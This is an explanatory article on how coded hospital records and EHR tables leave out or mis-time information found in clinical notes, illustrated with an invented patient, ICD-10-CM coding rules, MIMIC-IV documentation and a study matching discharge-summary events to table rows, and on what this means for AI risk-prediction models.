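# What coded hospital records leave out compared with clinical notes, and the risks for AI models that predict patient risk

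## How one hospital stay is recorded in tables and in notes

A hospital's electronic health record for each patient contains structured data and narrative notes. Structured data are entries in fixed fields, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory results, vital signs, orders and medication records. Narrative notes are free text written by clinicians, such as a doctor's progress note, a nurse's note or the discharge summary that closes the stay. Researchers studying thousands of patients have good reason to start with structured data. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* that codes have a consistent meaning and are already in tables, while notes vary from writer to writer and take a lot of labour or computing to analyse. But some of what clinicians write never reaches a table, so software that predicts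 from tables alone cannot use it.

Mrs. Hale, an invented patient, is 79 and comes to an emergency department on a Monday evening. Three notes cover her stay.

> **Monday 19:10, doctor.** Two days of burning pain behind the breastbone, 7 out of 10 at its worst, worse lying flat. Denies breathlessness. Known high blood pressure. Has taken shop-bought ibuprofen daily for a month for her knee. I suspect the ibuprofen has inflamed her stomach. Heart attack unlikely, will rule out.
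>
> **Tuesday 06:40, nurse.** Pain resolved overnight. Needed my arm and a frame to reach the bathroom. Daughter says she climbed the stairs alone until last week. No longer walks unaided.
>
> **Wednesday 11:00, doctor, discharge summary.** Chest pain, heart attack excluded. High blood pressure. Home with daughter.

The same stay leaves these rows in the tables. (Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle; pantoprazole lowers stomach acid.)

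| Time | Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 18:50 | Order | Troponin, two samples three hours apart |
| Mon 19:00 | Vital signs | Heart rate 88, blood pressure 146/80, oxygen saturation 97% |
| Mon 19:05 | Laboratory result | Troponin normal |
| Mon 19:30 | Order | Pantoprazole 40 mg |
| Mon 19:55 | Medication record | Pantoprazole 40 mg given |
| Mon 22:05 | Laboratory result | Troponin normal |
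| Tue 06:00 | Vital signs | Heart rate 76, blood pressure 138/76, oxygen saturation 97% |
| Tue 09:15 | Order | Physiotherapy assessment |
| (no time) | Diagnosis codes | R07.9 Chest pain, unspecified; I10 Essential (primary) hypertension |

The tables record the chest pain as R07.9, but leave out its rating of 7 out of 10 and the burning quality that pointed to the stomach. They also have no row for breathlessness, which the patient denied. Clinicians call such a denial a pertinent negative and write it down because it narrows the diagnosis. In the tables, the missing row could equally mean that nobody asked.

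The tables also omit "resolved overnight", so the rows look the same whether the pain lasted eight hours or until Wednesday. They don't include the suspected cause, ibuprofen, because Mrs. Hale bought it herself and there is no prescription to record. They also leave out her loss of mobility, which may matter most over the next few months. She climbed stairs alone last week and now needs a walking frame and someone's arm.

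Her case is made up, but the phrases are ordinary. *Text Knows What, Tables Know When* (Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared events in real discharge summaries with the tables from the same stays. Some events had no counterpart in the tables, such as "no seizure-like activity" and "pain resolved".

### Who fills in the tables, and why

"Structured data" loosely refers to the output of several systems, which different people fill in for different reasons. Much of the research uses one hospital's data from these systems, collected in MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) report in *MIMIC-IV* that it currently holds 546,028 hospital stays, with 94,458 stays in intensive care.

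Diagnosis codes are entries from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the hospital needs them to bill. According to *diagnoses_icd*, MIMIC's documentation page for the table of these codes, trained people assign them at discharge by reading the signed notes. The table has five columns: patient, stay, rank, code and ICD version. None of these columns records a time. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) warn in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that the rank is only a rough guide to importance, since the billing department has little incentive to get it exactly right. Coding rules and late entry remove further information.

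When a clinician orders an x-ray, a drug, a diet or a consultation, the system stores the date and time but little detail about the order itself. For example, the record of Mrs. Hale's troponin order does not include the reason for the test. Laboratory results are produced for patient care, so they tend to arrive promptly and include a number. Bacterial cultures are a partial exception. Laboratories usually report interim findings to the ward while a culture grows, but the MIMIC-IV table holds only the final interpretation, so a researcher cannot see what the doctors knew on the first day.

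Prescriptions and medication administration records are easy to confuse. A prescription is a request for a drug, whereas a nurse creates an administration record by scanning the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug when giving the dose. The Boston hospital introduced this scanning between 2014 and 2016, so for earlier years researchers often have the request without proof that the patient received the dose.

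Vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation) and most other bedside observations go into nursing flowsheets. A flowsheet is a grid with times along the top and observations down the side, where nurses pick from listed options or type a value. Jacques, Will and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*, cite earlier counts of 631 to 875 entries per nurse in a 12-hour shift, or about one a minute. Some of these entries need no typing because a monitor can transfer vital signs automatically.

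Flowsheets have features of both tables and notes. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, which describes another public collection of intensive care records, lists tables for nurses' assessments of pain and for patients' activity. If Mrs. Hale's nurse had filled in a pain row, it would have kept her score of 7 but not the fact that the pain was burning. A flowsheet cell can also hold a free-text comment, which is hidden behind an icon by default, according to *Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation*. Whether structured data omit pain therefore depends on which tables a researcher had and which rows the nurses on that ward used.

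The parts also differ greatly in how many entries they hold. *MIMIC-IV on FHIR* (Bennett, Ulrich and colleagues, 2023) converted the whole database into a standard exchange format and counted the entries of each kind.

| Part of the record | Who or what enters it | Main purpose | Median entries per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside charting in intensive care | Nurses and monitors | Care during the shift | 2,935 |
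| Laboratory results | The laboratory | Diagnosis and monitoring | 452 |
| Medication administrations | Nurses, by barcode scan | Tracking what the patient received | 240 |
| Diagnosis codes | Coders, at discharge | Billing | 22 |

These totals cover all of a patient's visits. According to MIMIC's *The chartevents table*, the bedside chart repeats many laboratory values, so the first total is somewhat inflated. Still, charted observations outnumber diagnoses by more than a hundred to one.

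How often measurements are recorded also depends on the ward. MIMIC-IV has frequent vital signs only for intensive care. On the ordinary geriatric ward in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, nurses took vital signs on admission and then during the morning and afternoon shifts, and typed them in by hand. A model that works well on minute-by-minute data from intensive care may have very little data to use for a patient like Mrs. Hale.

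Even a precise-looking time needs careful interpretation. MIMIC's *Time types* gives the example of a heart rate that a nurse charts at 04:00 and validates at 04:40. The value applied to the patient at 04:00 but entered the permanent record at 04:40. Other timestamps mark when a test was ordered, a sample was collected or a result arrived. Kumar and colleagues caution that any of these times can differ from when the illness itself changed.

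The notes in research databases are also incomplete. MIMIC-IV includes discharge summaries and radiology reports, but no nursing notes or daily progress notes. Its makers also removed the social history section from every summary to protect privacy. Mrs. Hale's doctor did not mention her walking in the discharge summary, so a researcher with both the tables and the notes from MIMIC-IV would still miss it.

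### Two kinds of model that read the tables

An early-warning model repeatedly scores a patient's risk of deterioration during a hospital stay, using the latest entries in the record. A score above a certain threshold prompts a nurse or doctor to look at the patient.

The simplest table-only models are points systems that experts drew up by hand. NEWS2, the standard score for adults in NHS hospitals in England, uses vital signs and leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the American records company Epic, is a trained model that uses more kinds of data. Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), a hospital guide for doctors, lists 16 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, oxygen use and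 a coma scale. One input is the clinician's neurological assessment, so a bedside judgement can get into a table-only model, but here it is recorded only as within defined limits or not.

Developers train a trajectory model on time-ordered sequences of past record entries to predict the entries that follow, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software turns each entry into a token, a unit from a fixed vocabulary (1,385 tokens in this paper), and puts the tokens in time order after a few that give the patient's demographics. Given Mrs. Hale's tokens up to Monday night, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until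 the simulated stay ends.

That produces one possible future. To estimate the probability that an outcome will occur within a time window, the software generates many futures and calculates the share in which the outcome first appears before the window closes. If 12 of 100 futures include a transfer to intensive care within the window, the estimated risk is 12%.

Counting events gives only a crude estimate of risk when the event is rare. A patient with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 will show no event in about 90% of batches of 100 draws (0.999 to the power of 100), which makes that patient look the same as someone with a tenth of the risk. Solo and colleagues get a finer estimate by using the probability the model gives the outcome at each step, whether or not the event is drawn.

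*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of trajectory models trained on the records of 118 million patients. Comet takes in and generates diagnoses, medication orders, laboratory results, the passage of time and other events. It can also use a visit's chief complaint if that is coded, so "chest pain" might reach it on the first evening. But a trajectory model works only with the tokens in its vocabulary, so if none stands for "pain resolved", the model can't take that in from Mrs. Hale's history or predict it for her.

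### How to tell whether a prediction is good

Both kinds of model are trained to predict a label, which is an outcome defined from the record. In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, the prediction is made at admission, and the label is cardiac arrest, mechanical ventilation or transfer to intensive care within the next 48 hours. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, the developers of the Epic index used death, transfer to intensive care and resuscitation. Labels like these are proxies for the patient getting worse. Staff decide whether to transfer a patient, and their decision depends on whether a bed is free as well as on how ill the patient is.

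Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and raises an alert for 120 of them (the counts are invented).

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| No alert | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who truly deteriorate, here 30 of 120, or 25%. A nurse who answers these alerts will find three false alarms for every real one. PPV falls when the outcome is rarer, even if the model's rates of hits and false alarms stay the same. With 10 deteriorating patients per 1,000 instead of 50, the model would catch 6 and wrongly flag about 94, for a PPV of 6%. Both measures also apply to diagnosis codes, with the code in place of the alert and the patient's actual condition in place of the outcome.

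AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated without a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. If the model ranks 38,000 of them correctly, its AUROC is 0.80. A model can have a respectable AUROC and a poor PPV, as this one does, and neither measure can be used to detect an error in the label.

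### Does the omission matter for prediction?

Notes can contain information missing from the table rows without improving a prediction. Let X be the rows available at the moment of prediction, N the notes written by then, and Y the outcome label. The notes can improve the prediction only where P(Y | X, N), the probability of Y given both, differs from P(Y | X), the probability given the rows alone. To affect care on the ward, the difference must also be big enough to change what somebody does.

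The tables arguably often lose little information. They omit that Mrs. Hale denied being breathless, but they include her oxygen saturation of 97%, and her two normal troponins are stronger evidence against a heart attack than anything she could have told the doctor. The physiotherapy order on Tuesday morning suggests that someone was worried about her walking. A model trained on enough similar patients might infer much of the notes' content from entries like these.

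However, *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* argues that clinicians often notice subtle signs of decline early, while the structured entries that warning scores rely on are frequently late or inconsistent. Orders are also an odd substitute for symptoms, because they exist only once a clinician has acted. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients' futures, argues more generally that "the recorded future is not purely biological", because it mixes changes in the patient with the habits of the people observing and treating them. A model that infers Mrs. Hale's frailty from a physiotherapy order will miss frailty in a patient whose nurse was too busy to ask for one. Evidence is therefore needed on whether measurements and orders make up for what the tables omit, and for which patients and outcomes.

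## Why coding rules and record-keeping drop content or date it late

The tables omit some information about Mrs. Hale because somebody followed the rules. Federal law requires American coders to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), a 121-page rulebook for the American version of the ICD. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) publishes it together with another federal body, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). The current edition runs from October 2026 to September 2027. Coders applied earlier editions to the stays in MIMIC-IV, and countries such as Australia and Canada have their own versions of the ICD.

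### From the bedside to the bill

On Monday evening Mrs. Hale describes a burning pain, and her doctor records it along with the suspicion about ibuprofen. On Wednesday the doctor sums up the stay in a discharge summary of a few lines, which omits both details. After she has gone home, a coder opens the signed notes, looks up chest pain in an alphabetical index, checks the entry against the full list of codes and chooses R07.9. If two notes conflict, the coder can ask the doctor which is right. The coder then lists the main reason for the admission first, and the hospital sends the bill.

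Coders have little time for each patient. *Field testing a new ICD coding system* reports that coding an acute hospital chart in Calgary takes about 15 to 20 minutes on average. Some insurers also cap the number of codes on a claim. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* found 6,493 Medicare cases that had reached the cap of 25 codes, so any further diagnoses may be missing.

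Coders also can't use everything in the notes, because CMS and NCHS require diagnoses to come from the doctor or other practitioner who is legally accountable for making them. They allow a short list of exceptions that nurses, dietitians or ambulance staff may document, including body mass index, the stage of a pressure ulcer, coma scores and social circumstances such as homelessness. The ability to walk is not on the list, so a coder can't assign a code based only on the nurse's observation that Mrs. Hale no longer walks unaided. ICD-10-CM does have codes for some kinds of dependence, such as confinement to bed, but a doctor has to document the problem first.

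The time between discharge and coding varies. At the teaching hospital studied in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, staff coded 321 of 445 sampled records within three days of discharge and the other 124 after four days or more. A surveillance network covering 91 emergency departments collected codes weekly and again 30 days later. *Diagnostic accuracy of the international classification of disease "I26" code* attributes the second collection to delays in charting, billing and coding.

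Staff may also revise codes during a stay, and MIMIC keeps only the final set, with no log of changes (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*). Researchers therefore can't tell which diagnoses were on file on, say, the second day. Giving a model the final codes as if they had been available throughout the stay inflates its performance scores.

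A diagnosis confirmed after discharge may never be coded. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza*, coders recorded influenza for 93.1% of the 2,450 hospital patients whose positive test result came back before discharge, but for only 32.7% of the 309 whose positive result came back afterwards. The laboratory data contained all 309 of those later results. The more likely reason for the gap is that doctors had already finished the discharge summary when the later results arrived. Patients who left before their result may also have been less ill, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of 60 percentage points.

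### What each rule removes

The table matches the main rules for hospital inpatients to the content that a code loses. The examples are invented.

| Rule for the coder | What the code loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out symptoms that routinely accompany a diagnosed disease | The symptoms | Cough in a patient with pneumonia |
| Code a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established | The doctor's doubt | "Probable pneumonia" becomes pneumonia |
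| Leave out abnormal results unless the doctor states their significance | The abnormality | A low sodium level that no doctor commented on |
| Leave out past conditions with no bearing on the stay; a "history of" code may cover those that affect care | Old illnesses, or most of their detail | A stomach ulcer 20 years ago |
| Use each code only once per stay | Repetition | Two separate bouts of chest pain share one R07.9 |

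Because of the rule on symptoms, a symptom code often means that nobody established a cause. Mrs. Hale has a code for chest pain because her doctor never settled on a diagnosis. If her troponin test had shown a heart attack, the coder would have coded the heart attack and left out the pain. A researcher who searches the codes for chest pain will therefore tend to miss the patients whose chest pain was most dangerous. Coders should still enter symptoms that don't routinely accompany the disease, so they have to judge what is routine.

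Under the rule on uncertain diagnoses, coders record an inpatient's uncertain diagnosis as if it were confirmed. CMS and NCHS apply this even to a diagnosis described as "still to be ruled out". If Mrs. Hale's summary had read "heart attack still to be ruled out", the coder would have recorded a heart attack. For an outpatient with the same words in the notes, the coder enters the symptom instead. HIV is an exception to the inpatient rule, since coders may enter it only when a doctor has confirmed it.

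The same rule leaves the ibuprofen out of the codes, because it covers diagnoses that the doctor documents at discharge and the doctor's suspicion appears only in Monday's note. If the doctor had written "probable gastritis from ibuprofen" in the summary, the coder would have recorded gastritis as a fact and added a code for the drug. ICD-10-CM can thus represent a cause, provided that the doctor repeats it at discharge. For certain pairs of conditions, coders must even assume that one led to the other when nobody wrote this down, unless the doctor documents otherwise. If Mrs. Hale also had chronic kidney disease, the coder would link it to her high blood pressure.

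An ordinary denial, such as "denies breathlessness", has no code. The nearest equivalent is a small group of observation codes for suspected conditions that doctors have ruled out. CMS and NCHS reserve these for "very limited circumstances" and forbid them when the patient has symptoms related to the suspected condition. Mrs. Hale had chest pain, so her coder couldn't use one to record that she had not had a heart attack.

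ICD-10-CM records severity for some conditions, with codes for the degree of a burn, the stage of a pressure ulcer, and scores on standard coma and stroke scales. But when there are several values, the rules tend to keep only one. If a burn has different degrees at one site, the coder enters the highest. For the stroke scale, only the first score is required, so a patient who improves from 18 to 4 during the stay may have only the 18 in the codes. The chest pain code R07.9 cannot show how severe the pain was or that it stopped on Monday night. A "history of" code would not help, because it is for a past condition that no longer exists, and this pain was the reason for the admission.

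These losses affect some models more than others. A model that reads laboratory data loses little from the rule on abnormal results, because a low sodium level that no doctor mentioned is still in the laboratory table with its exact value. But a doctor's doubt or a patient's denial is usually recorded only in the notes.

### The present-on-admission flag

For most diagnosis codes, the only timing information in American hospital claims is the present-on-admission flag, a letter the coder adds after choosing the codes. Y means the condition was present when a clinician ordered the inpatient admission, and N means it was not. U means the notes have too little information to tell, and W means the doctor could not determine clinically whether the condition was present. Some codes are exempt and have no letter.

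The present-on-admission flag helps separate illnesses that patients bring with them from those that begin in hospital, but it shows only whether a condition was present when admission was ordered. A condition that starts an hour after the order gets the same N as one that starts on the ninth day. A dangerous heart rhythm that develops in the emergency department before a doctor orders admission gets a Y, even though it began after the patient arrived.

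A condition can also get a Y even if nobody knew about it on admission, because CMS and NCHS set no deadline for the doctor to identify it. In one of their examples, a patient arrives with pneumonia and the doctor names the bacterium, *Pseudomonas*, a few days later. The code that includes the bacterium still gets a Y. If a researcher gave a model all the Y codes at admission, the model would get the culture result days early.

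Codes that combine several facts cause the opposite problem. If a patient with chronic lung disease suddenly gets worse after admission, and one code covers both the disease and the worsening, the coder must enter N. The flag then makes a disease the patient may have had for years look new.

Mrs. Hale's chest pain and high blood pressure would both correctly get a Y, but the flag wouldn't show how the pain changed. Researchers using the Boston data don't have the flag at all, because the diagnosis table in MIMIC-IV has no column for it.

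### What the times in a row mean

Other tables do contain times, often several for one entry, but none of them marks the onset of the illness.

| Time | What happened then | What it can be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | A clinician requested a test or drug | The start of the problem |
| Collected | Staff took the sample | The moment when the result was known |
| Resulted | The laboratory released the result | The moment when the value became abnormal |
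| Given | A nurse recorded giving a dose | The moment when the patient first needed it |
| Charted | The time to which a nurse assigned an observation | The exact minute of the measurement |
| Filed | Staff entered or validated the value | The time at which the value was true |

Mrs. Hale's troponin results are timed 19:05 and 22:05, when staff drew the blood. At 19:10 her doctor wrote "will rule out" because the laboratory had not yet reported a result. MIMIC's *labevents* documentation describes one column that usually holds the collection time and another that holds the time when the result became available to clinicians. A developer who treats the collection time as the time of availability gives the model a normal troponin result before the doctor could have seen it.

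Nurses used to divide the day into hourly blocks on paper charts, and many electronic charts still work this way. According to MIMIC's guide to its time columns, an observation from 04:23 is often charted at 04:00. The filed time can also come before the charted time, since a nurse may assess a patient's coma score at 03:50, file it at once and assign it to 04:00. Charted times are more exact for heart rate and other continuously monitored vital signs.

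A developer may need both the charted time, which is the better guide to when the patient's blood pressure fell, and the filed time, which shows when a model on the ward could have used the reading. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* keeps both for nurses' assessments and bedside charting. Neither would help date Mrs. Hale's pain, which began two days before her first row and ended during the night, at a time that only the nurse's note narrows down.

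### How late entries are

*Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* found that staff on an ordinary ward without wireless monitors recorded vital signs an average of 44.7 minutes after taking them. With the monitors, the average delay fell to 4.3 minutes.

The same comparison timed calls to the rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients on wards. Without wireless monitors, staff called the team an average of 41.8 minutes after the measurement, about three minutes before the average measurement reached the record. The order must have varied between patients, but an early-warning model reading those records would often have received the worrying measurements at about the time staff were calling for help.

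Staff record events with less delay during a resuscitation, but the intervals that matter are also shorter. *Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader* compared the true times of six steps with the times that staff recorded. The median gap was 171 seconds with the hospital's usual system and 38 seconds with a tablet application. With the usual system, the median gap was 223 seconds for the first dose of adrenaline and 76 seconds for the first defibrillation. Errors of that size hardly affect a risk score that updates every few hours, but they could reverse the apparent order of two treatments.

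Some recorded times are wrong because nurses enter them to suit the record system. In interviews for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, one nurse described checking off all of a morning's patient education items at noon. Another described agreeing with a doctor to give 8 units of insulin while the written order still specified 6. The nurse might give the dose before the doctor corrected the order, yet the recorded time would look "perfect". Interviews can't show how common this is, but they show that a dose recorded after its order may have been given before it.

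A diagnosis can be coded months after it appears in the notes. Ford, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *What evidence is there for a delay in diagnostic coding of RA*, studied 294 British general-practice patients who received their first code for rheumatoid arthritis between 2005 and 2008. Three annotators read each piece of free text from the year or more before the code, looking for mentions of disease-modifying drugs, which specialists generally start only after a definite diagnosis. In 64 patients (22%), such a drug appeared in the text more than 14 days before the diagnosis code. In these patients, the first mention of rheumatoid arthritis in the text, where there was one, came a median of 214.5 days before the code, compared with 14 days in the other patients.

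A hospital specialist typically diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis first, then writes to the patient's own doctor. Ford and colleagues found much of the relevant text filed under general codes such as "letter from specialist", which suggests that practices stored the letters without coding their contents. The annotators did not mark negation, so a note that ruled out the disease would also have counted as a mention. Of the 64 patients with early mentions of a drug, 44 also had an early code for one, so software could have flagged possible disease in most of them from codes alone.

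*Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* applied that idea to more common diseases. It identified when other data in a patient's record already implied a diagnosis, then measured how long the diagnosis took to appear in a structured field. The mean delay was 166 days for diabetes and nearly 600 days for high blood pressure. Diagnoses that clinicians entered themselves appeared soonest, and those from insurance claims appeared latest. The means exclude patients who already had the diagnosis on file or received it early, so they overstate the delay for a typical patient.

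Even so, a delay of many months complicates trajectory modelling. A model that learns when the code for high blood pressure tends to appear is learning partly about the disease and partly about when someone enters the code.

### When a code deserves more trust than a note

Selective coding can also be a strength. Notes contain guesses, copied passages and passing mentions, whereas a coder needs a doctor's statement that the patient has the condition. For a secondary diagnosis, CMS and NCHS also require that the condition affected care, for example by needing treatment or tests or by lengthening the stay. An old illness mentioned only in passing should therefore not be coded. For a researcher studying which problems mattered during a stay, a short list of codes may be more useful than a list of every disease named in the notes.

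Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, argue that British general practitioners code the diagnoses they are confident about and use free text when they are less sure. This is plausible, because these doctors choose the codes themselves. But the paper doesn't measure their confidence, and its authors work for Mendelian, a company whose software reads only structured data. They also acknowledge that the software doesn't examine most of the information in the record.

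The argument is weaker for American inpatients, because the rules give "probable pneumonia" the same code as certain pneumonia, so the code doesn't show how sure the doctor was. Coders also don't check whether the patient met the clinical criteria for the disease, since the doctor's statement is enough. Even in British general practice, *Measuring Diagnostic Quality* cautions that a code may stand for a working diagnosis. In England, a payment scheme rewards practices for some diseases but excludes codes for suspected disease, which gives doctors a reason to choose the definite code.

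Codes for rheumatoid arthritis, for example, vary widely in reliability. Ford and colleagues report that researchers generally consider British codes for inflammatory arthritis reliable, but they also cite an American hospital study in which a single code for rheumatoid arthritis had a PPV of only 19%, while an algorithm that included information from the notes reached 94%. Whether a code is more trustworthy than a note therefore depends on who chose it, why, and whether other entries support it.

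The rules specify what coders should leave out, but not how often they leave it out. Coders can disagree about which symptoms are routine, overlook a line in a long chart, or follow a hospital policy that keeps past conditions the national rules would leave out. A fact that is never coded may also be recorded as a laboratory value or a flowsheet entry. Researchers have to compare the notes and tables from the same hospital stays to find out how much is lost.

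## Matching notes to tables, event by event

To measure the loss, Kumar and colleagues listed the events in discharge summaries and looked for each one in the tables from the same hospital stay. About a third had a row with the same meaning at about the same time, and another third had no matching row. The first version of the paper covered 2,756 events from 19 stays. An expanded version covers 8,439 events, and the shares barely changed.

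### From a discharge summary to a timeline

A large language model extracted the events. It was instructed to include symptoms, diagnoses, tests, treatments, outcomes and denials, as long as each made sense on its own. It had to split "fever and rash" into two events and keep any word that changes the meaning, such as "no" or "possible". It also gave each event a time in hours from admission, with negative numbers for events before admission.

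A model following these rules would read Mrs. Hale's Monday note and extract burning chest pain at −48 hours, daily ibuprofen at about −720 hours and "no breathlessness" at 0. But Kumar and colleagues used only discharge summaries. Mrs. Hale's summary leaves out the ibuprofen, the walking frame and her denial of breathlessness, so they would not have counted any of these.

The model built each timeline in seven steps:

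1. Extract the central events, such as admission or discharge, that help to date the others.
2. Estimate the hours between pairs of central events, with a confidence score for each estimate.
3. Turn these estimates into a first timeline.
4. Retrieve the table rows most similar to each central event, and correct the event's time if a row justifies it.
5. Extract all the other events and date each one relative to a central event.
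6. Combine everything into a full timeline.
7. Retrieve similar rows for every event and correct the times again.

To find similar rows, software converts each event and each row into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an event can match a row that uses different words.

### A third found, a third missing

Kumar and colleagues then searched the tables for a match to each event. Software retrieved a candidate row, scored from 0 to 1 how well it preserved the event's meaning, and calculated the time gap between the row and the event. In the first version of the paper, an event counted as well captured if the score was at least 0.6 and the gap was no more than 12 hours.

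| Outcome | What it means | First version (2,756 events) | Expanded version (8,439 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well captured | A row has the same meaning at about the same time | 35.7% | 33.5% |
| Absent | No row matches | 34.8% | 35.1% |
| Wrong time | A row matches, but its time is too far off | 15.3% | 17.3% |
| Not equivalent | The closest row has a different meaning | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Detail lost | A row matches but omits something important, such as severity | 3.0% | 4.6% |

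How serious this is depends on what information a model needs. If it only needs a record that an event happened at some point, events with a wrong time or a lost detail may still be usable. Adding them to the well-captured events brings the total in the expanded version to 55%. An early-warning model also needs the time of each event, so the 33.5% figure is more relevant to it.

For the first version, Kumar and colleagues also sorted the 960 absent events by content.

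| Content | Absent events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 170 | "no seizure-like activity", "no deformity" |
| Symptom descriptions | 52 | "substernal chest pain for 1 day" |
| Patterns over time | 44 | "pain resolved", "improving clots" |
| Severity | 40 | "stage IIIA", "moderate defect", "EF 55%" |
| Resolution | 31 | "resolved", "improved", "stable" |
| Cause | 25 | "after surgery", "complication" |
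| Functioning | 13 | Mobility, activity, independence |

Denials are by far the largest group, as expected from the coding rules. Splitting lists into separate events also increases their count, because "no fever, chills or cough" becomes three denials. The low count for functioning may be due more to discharge summaries, which can omit it as Mrs. Hale's does, than to tables.

The seven groups add up to 375 events, counting some events more than once, so at least 61% of the absent events fit none of them. The groups are still good examples of what tables omit.

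Many absent events may also be unimportant for prediction. Kumar and colleagues rated 312 events in the first version as highly relevant to forecasting. The tables captured 51.6% of these well and lacked 19.2%. Across all events, they captured 35.7% well and lacked 34.8%. Kumar and colleagues fairly emphasise how many important events the tables missed, but the tables did much better on these events than on the rest. A developer who reads only the headline figure of 35% would overestimate how much useful content the tables lack.

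### How far apart the times are

For events with a counterpart in the tables, the median gap between the two times was 4.3 hours in the expanded version, and 79.3% of the gaps were within 24 hours. The first version reported closer agreement, with a median of 2.6 hours and 90.1% within 24 hours. But it also listed gaps of more than 24 hours for 247 of the 1,796 events with a counterpart, so the share within 24 hours would be at most 86%.

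These gaps don't measure documentation lag. A discharge summary may date an event only as "hospital day 2", and the model has to convert that into hours. Some of the 4.3 hours could therefore come from the model's estimate, even if a nurse charted the event on time. The researchers also had to supply any times attached to diagnosis codes, since MIMIC doesn't record times for them.

The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction. The best-scoring timelines were the ones the model had already corrected using table rows. If Kumar and colleagues used these timelines for the comparison, some of the agreement came from that correction.

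Of the 422 wrong-time events in the first version, 175 were off by 12 to 24 hours and 96 by more than 72 hours. Kumar and colleagues attribute the long gaps to documentation lag, retrospective coding and summaries that mention symptoms from before the admission. The last of these isn't a fault in the tables, because the hospital could not have charted, for example, a fever that began at home three days before the patient arrived.

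### Table rows improve the dates, but only slightly

The seven steps were mainly meant to test whether table rows make a timeline more accurate. Kumar and colleagues compared the model's timelines with expert-annotated reference timelines, using 20 discharge summaries in the first version and 40 in the expanded one. They also ran the process without steps 4 and 7, so that the model had only the text. In both the first and expanded versions, table rows helped to date events but hardly changed which events the model found.

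The first version tested seven language models. DeepSeek V3.2 found the most reference events, 58.8%, and the share was the same with and without table rows. This is largely because the model takes its events from the text and uses the rows only to adjust their times, so a row cannot add an event that the summary omits.

Kumar and colleagues measured the accuracy of the dates in two ways. One score, which runs from 0 to 1, rises as the model's times get closer to the reference times. Table rows raised this score for all seven models, but by no more than 0.010. The other measure, concordance, is the share of event pairs that the model puts in the right order. It rose for five models and fell for two, and both falls were larger than any of the rises. Because there were so few summaries, they did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

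The gains were small partly because table rows supported or refined the times of only 22.5% of events. All seven models dated those events more accurately. Breaking the task into steps had a bigger effect than adding rows. DeepSeek V3.2 found only 42.0% of the reference events when it had to produce the whole timeline at once.

### What "absent" means here

The 35.1% figure depends on how well a language model extracted the events. In the expanded version, the best timelines matched 3,931 of the 8,066 reference events, or 49%. Some of the misses are probably differences in wording, because the software accepted only very close matches. But the true share of absent events would be higher than 35.1% if the model found laboratory results more easily than passing remarks about symptoms, and lower if it was especially good at finding denials.

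Only one person annotated the reference timeline for each case, so there is no way to tell how often a second expert would have listed different events. The 8,439 events also come from a few dozen patients at most, so one long summary full of denials can noticeably change the result.

Kumar and colleagues looked for each event from the text in the tables, but did not count table entries that the text omits. Mrs. Hale's tables show an oxygen saturation of 97% on Tuesday morning, which none of her notes mention. An intensive care patient has thousands of such entries. The study therefore shows that tables omit much of what discharge summaries contain, but not which of the two contains more information.

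"Absent" also means absent from the MIMIC tables, which hold only part of what the hospital stores. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this could make. They used fixed rules and language models to turn 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV into tables. Three doctors checked samples of the model-extracted content and found 92.2% to 99.8% of the items correct, depending on the section. The researchers then looked for the closest existing table for each section of the summaries.

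| Content of the discharge summary | Closest existing table in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|
| Mental status and activity level at discharge | None |
| Findings of the physical examination | None |
| Medication list at discharge | None |
| Doctors' selected results, such as interpretations of scans | None |
| Allergies (169,595 stays) | Diagnosis codes, for 2,211 stays |
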